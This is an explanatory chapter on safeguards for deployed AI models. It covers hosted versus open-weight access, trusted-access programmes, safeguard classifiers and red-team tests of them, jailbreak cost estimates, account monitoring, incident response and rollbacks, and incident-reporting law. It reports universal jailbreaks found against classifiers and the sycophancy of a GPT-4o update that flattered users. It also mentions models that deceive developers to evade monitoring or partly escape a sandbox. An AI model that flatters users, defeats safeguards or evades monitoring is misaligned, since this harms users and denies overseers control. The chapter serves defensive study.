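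Anthropic used the two middle forms at once in June 2026. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on 9 June and kept Claude Mythos, the version without them, for trusted organisations. Three days later the US government restricted Fable 5 because a jailbreak could get it to help with hacking. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. No one can restrict access in this way to a model that people have already downloaded.

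Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary between hosted access and downloadable weights. Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer update the filters, see how people use the model or shut it down. A licence may still help the developer sue a company that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal running the model in private.

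Hosted access also varies in how much control the developer keeps. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model or use an interface without certain filters. These arrangements can add weaknesses that are hard to fix, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The dispute over open weights

Open weights have large practical benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Its engineers can adapt the model, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. AISI lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack in AISI's tests cost about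 $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open. There is also a political argument that open release keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

The argument against releasing model weights openly is that developers lose control of the model, and this has already led to some harm. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. On hacking, supporters of openness argue that it lets more people look for flaws and fix them. Zhang doubts that this will be enough, because defenders have to block every possible exploit and an attacker needs only one that works.

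AISI's measurements show that defenders have little time. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and the simulated networks had no staff defending them.

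The lag in months can also be misleading. The closed models of April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI's July results do not show how soon open models will match them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. The safeguards on the earlier open models had also hardly hindered AISI's testers.

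Developers often defend an open release by pointing to the models that people can already download. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Zhang reports that other open-weight models did about as well. This argument rests on marginal risk, the extra risk from each release, and small increases can still add up over successive releases.

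In the earlier example of twenty groups a year, a filter that stops 95% of attempts would let the model give each group that gets past it a 1% chance of success and still meet the tolerance of 0.01 successes a year. Open release would remove that filter, so the model could give each group at most a 0.05% chance (20 × 0.0005 = 0.01). The developer would have to achieve this twentyfold reduction mainly by filtering the model's training data, since anyone with the weights can remove refusal training. Open release would also remove any identity checks that had kept some of the twenty groups out.

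For models well below every dangerous threshold, the benefits of open weights should usually outweigh the risks. For a model near the frontier in hacking or biology, it is sensible to offer hosted access first and consider releasing the weights later, so that the developer can learn how people try to misuse the model while it can still respond. A hospital that needs the weights then has to wait or use an older model. That is a real drawback, but the developer can still release the weights after a delay, and it can't recall them once they are published.

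### Identity checks, trusted users and limits

Hosted access lets a developer treat users differently, which matters most when good and bad uses look the same. A thief and a security tester hired by a bank may both ask a model to break into the bank's server. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request doesn't reliably show this. Anthropic decided to block such requests for all Fable 5 users until it had better ways to restrict this use to people it knew to be legitimate.

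OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a programme for identifying those people. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex, at first using automated identity checks. In April OpenAI added higher tiers for users willing to do more to prove that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff. TestingCatalog reports that the most permissive tier went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

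OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security expertise and the defensive work they plan to do. It weighs their identity, the intended use and the risk when deciding whether to approve them, and approved applicants may receive different permissions. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that the first named participants included security researchers, software security groups and large companies. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for using its models. Anthropic limited access to Mythos more narrowly, supplying it only to trusted organisations and not inviting individuals to apply as OpenAI did.

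An identity check confirms who opened an account, but it does not prevent a thief from stealing the login later or an approved company's employee from misusing it. An account with extra permissions is more valuable to steal, so the developer should require stronger login security for it and monitor it more closely. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and shut out people who deserve access. An unpaid volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them, yet a flaw in that software could affect thousands of companies. A programme that admits only established firms would leave that volunteer with weaker tools than some attackers have.

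Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given period. They slow down anyone who has to try many times, but do little against someone who needs one answer. In a test of Anthropic's classifiers, people made about 198,000 attempts before the test ended and found one serious weakness. At 1,000 requests a day, a single account would need more than six months to make that many attempts. An attacker can open more accounts, so the limit only works if accounts are hard to get, which again depends on identity checks. Large business customers need far higher limits, and a developer should know more about them in return.

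Finally, a developer can expand access in stages. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the US government intervened. With fewer users at first, a fault affects fewer people and the developer can fix it before expanding access. But vetted early users are unlikely to behave like the criminals who come later, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold. Testers paid to attack the model provide better evidence at that stage.

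### How a safeguard classifier decides

A safeguard classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. An input classifier checks the user's request. An output classifier checks the model's reply as the model writes it, so it can stop the reply partway through. An exchange classifier checks the request and reply together, because some replies look harmless without the request. Activation probes, like those OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, use internal activity that the main model has already computed, so they add almost no computation.

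*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. For example, the classifier should allow explanations of school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generates thousands of requests and replies of both kinds. Other programs translate and reword these examples and add known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from the results and from ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, staff can revise the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

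A lower classifier threshold catches more harm but blocks more honest users. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals, such as an increase in refusals of no more than half a percentage point on a set of ordinary conversations.

Anthropic sets the threshold for blocking hacking requests more cautiously. It sorts requests into four categories and adds a "safety margin", in which it knowingly blocks requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

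| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Writing secure code, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with occasional mistakes |

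Most of the people who make the requests in the third row are defenders. Anthropic blocks many of these requests as a margin, so that fewer of those in the second row get through.

### Testing Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They were trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. That is the right target because someone trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

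*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the successor, using eight questions. The successor uses an activation probe to check all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger exchange classifier. It then combines the probe's and classifier's scores.

| | 2025 prototype | Revised 2025 version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | About 4,700 hours of human attacks | Automated attacks on chemical weapons questions | About 1,700 hours of human attacks |
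| Result | None of 113 reports answered all ten questions | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% | One serious weakness; no attack answered all eight questions |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
| Added computing cost | No figure | 23.7% | 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers added |

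The first two columns of the 2025 results describe different systems, so combining them makes the results look better than they are. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. The more practical version was tested with automated attacks, which cannot adapt as people do. It also became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless chemistry questions, an increase hidden by the average over all traffic.

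The evidence for the 2026 system is more convincing because the same system had a low refusal rate and was tested by human attackers. Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusals on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the classifier's decisions affect users. But the evidence that it resists attacks better than the previous generation is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that it uses less computation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect to find between three and four in the 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system. Even if the new system were no stronger, they would find one or none by luck in about one in nine such tests.

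Both tests also exposed problems that the classifiers' scores did not show. In 2025, one apparent success came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. In 2026, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against an intermediate design that had withstood the paid testers. The experts needed a lot of effort and automated tools, but a developer relying on the paid test alone would have overestimated how well the design protected the model.

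A jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that had worked against the older classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two is a reason for caution, since an attacker will look for the jailbreak that harms the answers least.

### How long it takes experts to defeat safeguards

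With companies' cooperation, AISI attacks their models and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

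That fortyfold improvement did not extend to every subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team, describes one model that took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time needed ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to defeat, which Davies takes as evidence that the gains come from companies' investment in safeguards.

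In the latest test, from May 2026, Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If this figure is comparable with those from earlier tests, it suggests that strong protection has spread from biology to hacking, where ten minutes would once have been unsurprising, though one measurement cannot establish that. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so the expert hours needed to break the safeguards may fall again even if the safeguards don't change.

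These hours are useful for comparing models but a poor guide to risk. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. But a novice may only have to copy a jailbreak that an expert has published, at least until the developer blocks it. AISI also cautions that getting a model to answer does not make the answer accurate or usable.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much money, rather than time, an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak. Researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They estimated the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. An organised criminal group could afford to spend $14,000. The figures assume an attacker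 who makes little effort, and FAR.AI held back some of the attacks it knew.

The gap between models matters more than the exact prices. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok, so one company's investment in safeguards protects the public mainly against misuse of capabilities that other models lack. AISI similarly argues for protecting the most capable models first, because delaying misuse gives defenders time to prepare.

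### Ten million requests a day

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model gets 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

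Whether this is acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flagged request. If the system only blocked the request, it would wrongly refuse one request in a thousand, affecting 10,000 people a day. Many companies would accept that. If the system closed the account, it would expel about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. If a person reviewed each flag for five minutes, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, who would see so few real cases that they might start to dismiss every flag.

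A second, more expensive check can reduce the false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares three designs. The last has a looser first check that flags 5.5% of all traffic and catches 99% of harmful requests.

| Design | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Requests needing the second check |
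|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 10,000 | None |
| Second check on whatever the first flags | 90 | 100 | About 10,000 |
| Looser first check, then the second | 94 | 5,500 | About 550,000 |

In the second design, nearly half of the flags are correct, so a few people could review them all. Even if the second check costs 100 times as much per request as the first, it adds only about 10% to the total cost, because it runs on one request in a thousand. However, five more harmful requests get through.

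The third design recovers most of those five but flags 55 times as many harmless requests as the second. It resembles the 2026 system, which also passed 5.5% of traffic to the second check and ultimately refused 0.05%. The third design suits a system that blocks replies automatically. Before closing an account or calling the police, a company should require something closer to the second design and then have a person review the case.

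The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the same unusual wording gets past both, the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier agreed less often than two external classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine different types of check.

The figure of 100 harmful requests is also invented, and a real company would not know the true number. If there were 1,000, the first check would catch 950 and still flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Almost one flag in eleven would then be correct, even though the classifier had not improved. A company cannot judge its alarms from the classifier's error rates alone. It also has to check a random sample of unflagged traffic, which is the only way to estimate how much harm the classifier misses.

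### Monitoring accounts over time

No threshold for single requests will catch the customer described earlier, who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps. An exchange classifier checks only one conversation at a time, so a careful person can start a new conversation for each step.

In account-level monitoring, the developer keeps conversations, or summaries of them, and another model reviews each account's history for requests that are dangerous in combination. The monitoring can also link accounts that share a payment card or a device. Anthropic includes "offline monitoring" among Fable 5's safeguards. Such monitoring runs after the model has replied, so it can be slow and thorough. It cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can stop a long project before it is finished.

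A simpler version counts each user's flags. Suppose the example above involves 500,000 users who each make 20 requests a day. Over 30 days, an average user would collect 0.6 false flags. If the flags fell at random, about 200 users, or one in 2,500, would collect five or more. Waiting for five flags would therefore reduce false alarms from 300,000 a month to about 200. A person who made ten openly harmful requests would still almost certainly reach five flags.

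Classifiers repeatedly flag toxicologists, security testers and people who study AI safeguards by mistake, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect. Counting flags per user would therefore pick out these researchers first. A researcher who loses an account in the middle of a project can lose months of work, and others may avoid asking legitimate questions for fear of losing theirs. A developer can reduce the damage by recording which users it has verified, having a person read the case before closing an account, and offering a prompt appeal. Anthropic also runs a programme through which researchers can report Fable 5 jailbreaks, which gives them a recognised way to test for jailbreaks.

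Monitoring also reduces the privacy of users who mean no harm. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and monitoring their accounts means keeping a record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. A company that promises a law firm to delete its conversations at once cannot review them a month later. It has to turn the firm down, exempt it from review or find a compromise, such as keeping only risk scores and storing the full text only after several flags. This compromise misses some patterns of misuse, because requests that look harmless on their own get low scores. Short storage periods also miss some misuse, since a patient person can spread a project over a longer time.

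Keeping months of private conversations helps most where the possible harm is severe and takes many steps, as with biological weapons. For minor harms, blocking individual requests prevents most of the harm, and keeping the conversations would be hard to justify.

Each company can also monitor only its own service. Someone can ask one company's model the first question and another's the second, and neither company would see the whole project. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but an innocent researcher wrongly flagged by one company would then come under suspicion at the others. Strict monitoring may also drive some users to open-weight models that run on their own computers. Many would switch for the same reason as the hospital, to keep their data private, but anyone planning harm could switch too, and no developer would see what they asked.

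## Responding to incidents and withdrawing a model

Some misuse and faults will get past every control on a released model. The developer then has to decide, often within hours and on poor evidence, whether to restrict a service that many people are using. An incident response plan lets the developer settle as much of this decision as possible in advance.

### What to settle before release

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts an incident response plan from cybersecurity for companies that host their own models. The company must first define what counts as an incident and what evidence will trigger a response. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same skills. Staff then call an emergency meeting and decide whether to move everyone except safety-critical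 customers to the previous model. The company's definition of an incident should be wider than the law's, because a problem too small to report may be an early sign of a larger one. OpenAI's internal plan, for example, covers many kinds of safety incident, and staff check separately whether the law requires a report.

The plan also has to name who can restrict or stop the service, a role that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in companies' public documents. Automatic measures suit harm that is fast and irreversible, such as sending a pathogen design to a user, while people have to handle problems nobody foresaw. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point to Toyota, where any production line worker can pull a cord to halt the line, and to Amazon, where customer service agents can take a product off sale after reports of defects. Sharing authority this widely makes both necessary and needless stops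 more likely. A developer could let many employees apply small, reversible restrictions but let only a few shut down the whole service, with deputies to cover nights and holidays.

Staff then need to rehearse their response to both likely events and rare, severe ones. A useful rehearsal moves some real traffic to the older model, because this can reveal problems that a written plan would not, such as the lack of a feature customers now depend on. The company also needs enough chips to serve everyone with the older model, and if it has given those chips to another project, the rollback has to wait. Rolling back helps only if the older model does not have the same flaw.

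The developer should tell customers what will happen to them if it restricts or withdraws a model. An ambulance service that uses the model to sort emergency calls might stay on a list of approved users, move to an older model, switch to ordinary software or go back to human dispatchers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want contracts to require a fallback wherever an interruption could cause serious harm, and to state that the developer may restrict the model.

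### During an incident

The first sign of an incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or a journalist. Whoever receives it has to work out whether it is a real incident, a harmless activity such as an authorised security test, or a false alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its internal agents is a good precedent because it makes pausing the default when staff cannot quickly tell which it is.

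The next step is to limit the harm without destroying the evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal on an online forum, recommends that staff secure the logs and record the exact versions of the model within the first six hours, before anyone settles on an explanation. Limiting harm and gathering evidence sometimes conflict. Security teams occasionally leave an intruder alone to learn what the intruder wants. This is reasonable for a slow theft of documents, but reckless if each extra hour could help someone make a weapon.

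A developer restores service first with the fallbacks and then with the corrected model. A developer that loses money every day the model is offline has a strong incentive to restart too early, so someone else should check the correction. Drug companies already work this way. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe how AstraZeneca and others paused COVID-19 vaccine trials after participants fell ill. Independent safety boards investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed their advice. The process was slow, but it kept the companies from deciding on their own that it was safe to restart.

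Meanwhile, investigators look for the root cause and identify everyone affected. The company also has to inform customers, the authorities and any other developer whose models may have the same flaw. Legal deadlines usually start when the company learns of the incident, so someone has to write the first report while colleagues are still trying to contain the problem.

### From blocking a user to shutting down

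O'Brien, Ee and Williams divide the possible corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine.

| Correction | Examples | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account; keep only approved users | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Attackers open new accounts or steal approved ones |
| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour, users or applications | Harm that needs volume, such as disinformation | One answer may be enough |
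| Restrict abilities | Filter outputs, switch off fine-tuning, limit how far the model acts alone | One dangerous ability | Honest users lose the ability too |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing | Harm in particular settings | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it, bar its return until an independent review | Severe harm that nobody can confine | Everyone loses the service |

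Two of their hypothetical cases show how a developer can choose between restricting a model and withdrawing it. In one, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical, and somebody uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it several months later. In the other, criminals use another company's leaked model to write attacks that defeat a developer's filters faster than staff can repair them. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but the leaked model could also help criminals break into those customers' accounts, so the developer withdraws its own model completely.

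Complete withdrawal is easiest when a model is new. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, when hardly anyone had built anything on either. Once thousands of businesses have connected a model to their own software, a shutdown breaks their products and may send them to a competitor. In an emergency service or a power company, a shutdown could cause deaths. Wide use also increases the harm a flaw can do, so withdrawal becomes more disruptive as the need for it grows. Fallbacks that customers have tested are the best way to limit the disruption.

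A publisher cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It can take down the file, warn users and release a corrected version, but people who want the flaw will keep the old version. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore exclude open models from their scheme. Companies that host a closed model for its developer are an intermediate case. If they hold the weights, the developer needs a contract that requires them to shut down their copies too.

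### OpenAI's rollback in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a model update. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users had the update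 for four or five days, in a milder form on the last day.

OpenAI was well prepared to reverse the change. It had a quick partial fix and a recent version to return to, and few customers could have come to depend on a model that was only days old. It was much less prepared to recognise the problem. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its test scores were good and the users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it had no measurement of the problem that could trigger a delay.

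User approval was an especially poor warning signal because the update had partly trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People who enjoy flattery are also unlikely to report it as a fault. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since committed to announcing small updates too, and to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

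### Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing either model (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

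Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The State of AI reported that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the large cloud platforms to follow.

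Anthropic could evidently switch off a model quickly, and customers could fall back on its older models. But the order restricted only particular users, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. A developer that cannot tell its users apart cannot use the mildest corrections, which restrict only some of them. Checking the passports of hundreds of millions of people would be a heavy intrusion to prepare for one unusual order. A register of verified organisations, with named staff, would be more proportionate and could have kept some hospitals or security teams connected. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own nationality checks.

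The withdrawal also showed how little the government and the company had agreed in advance. The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags routine programming requests more often. Anthropic has an interest in calling the finding minor. Officials could not be sure on the first day that it was, and they could reverse a temporary withdrawal but not a serious attack. That argument supports a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

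Anthropic is drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes a shared playbook for responding. With such a scale, a government and a company that disagreed about a jailbreak could at least argue using the same criteria. People outside the industry need to do the scoring, though, because a low score keeps a company's product on sale.

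### Near misses and legal deadlines

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, passes on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

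The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI incidents, relies largely on news stories. It can alert a developer to harm that the press has already reported, but journalists seldom hear about near misses, such as an agent that partly escaped its sandbox. The number of entries also depends on how much the press covers AI, so it cannot show whether AI is becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Details of how the companies use this agreement are unclear.

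Governments have begun to require reports of the worst incidents. The EU's rules are in the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. California's are in SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Binding law |
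| Shortest deadline | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Other deadlines | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days |
| Deadline runs from | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Discovering the incident, or the imminent risk |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |

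After the first European report, a company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that it must also keep its records for at least five years. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law, including by ordering a recall. In California, a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to CalMatters (2025).

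The two sets of rules also differ in what they count as an incident. The EU code treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days. California's law counts unauthorised access to the weights only if it results in death or injury. A theft could therefore go unreported in California until someone is hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then. California does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Neither set of rules requires companies to report most close calls, so an AI company's equivalent of United's experience in 1974 might never be officially recorded.

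### Whether reports lead to corrections

There appear to be no public figures on how often a reported AI incident leads to a correction. A database built from news stories may record a company's promise to fix a fault without anyone checking later whether it did. California's Office of Emergency Services is not due to send the legislature its first annual summary, which will be anonymised, until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

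Individual cases show little about how often incident reports lead to corrective action. OpenAI changed its release process after the sycophantic update, and Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon finding. But both cases became famous because the companies withdrew a model, so they are bound to show corrective action. Warnings inside OpenAI in May and June 2026 did not stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A reporting system could collect thousands of forms without preventing any incidents. An agency could find out much more about whether reporting works by publishing each year how many reports it received, how many led to a verified change, and how long the change took.

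### Flooded regulators and exposed companies

One objection to reporting duties is that they will overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, which is a real risk where the criteria are vague. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, considers the EU code's reporting criteria unclear, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million regular users who die at half the world's average rate, or about 0.4% a year. Nearly 40,000 of them would die in a typical week, almost all for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A company cannot investigate every death, so the regulator has to explain what makes a suspicion reasonable.

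With clear criteria, the number of incident reports should be manageable, because few companies make frontier models and the legal duties cover only severe events. NASA handles far more aviation reports, over 100,000 a year, by screening them all and analysing only some in depth.

A more serious concern is that reporting could hurt honest companies. A developer with good monitoring finds more incidents than a careless one and may look worse for reporting them. The European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. In June 2026, researchers at one company found a weakness in another's model, the government learned of it, and hundreds of millions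 of people lost access. This gives anyone who finds another weakness a reason to keep it quiet, so the events may have discouraged openness despite these protections.

This is a good argument for changing who receives the reports, but not for abolishing the duty to report. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that reporting should be legally required because frontier AI, like nuclear power and aviation, could endanger national security. That is persuasive for severe harm, because a company that has just caused a disaster has the strongest motive to hide it. Reports of near misses need to go to a different body, one that cannot impose fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice of recipient as a basic part of the design.

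NASA's system would have to be adapted for AI developers, who would need protection from penalties more than anonymity. Removing a name protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a useful account of a model's failure will often identify its developer. As in aviation, the protection should cover only unintentional faults that a company reports promptly, and it should lapse if the company doesn't correct the fault.

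## Combining several layers of protection

Incident response limits harm after other measures have failed, so it is the last in a series of protective layers. Nuclear engineers call using several such layers defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), divides a reactor's protection into five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent of each level for a general-purpose model.

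| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Means | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction | Data filtering, refusal training |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control and surveillance systems | Classifiers, monitoring of agents |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems, accident procedures | Automatic stops that end a run and cancel its credentials |
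| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse | Extra measures, accident management | Withdrawing the model |
| 5 | Limit harm outside the plant | Off-site emergency response | Software repairs, vaccines and other preparations by society |

The IAEA puts prevention first because a nuclear plant generally performs worse and less predictably once it has left normal operation. It also holds that a plant should not run with one element of defence missing just because it has others. OpenAI's hacking tests of July 2026 would have broken that rule, because the company had switched off several safeguards without replacing them.

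The best-known picture of layered protection comes from James Reason, a British psychologist. Each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how Reason developed the picture over ten years, directly influenced by the engineer John Wreathall. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues apply it to AI, with slices for training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and the resilience of society.

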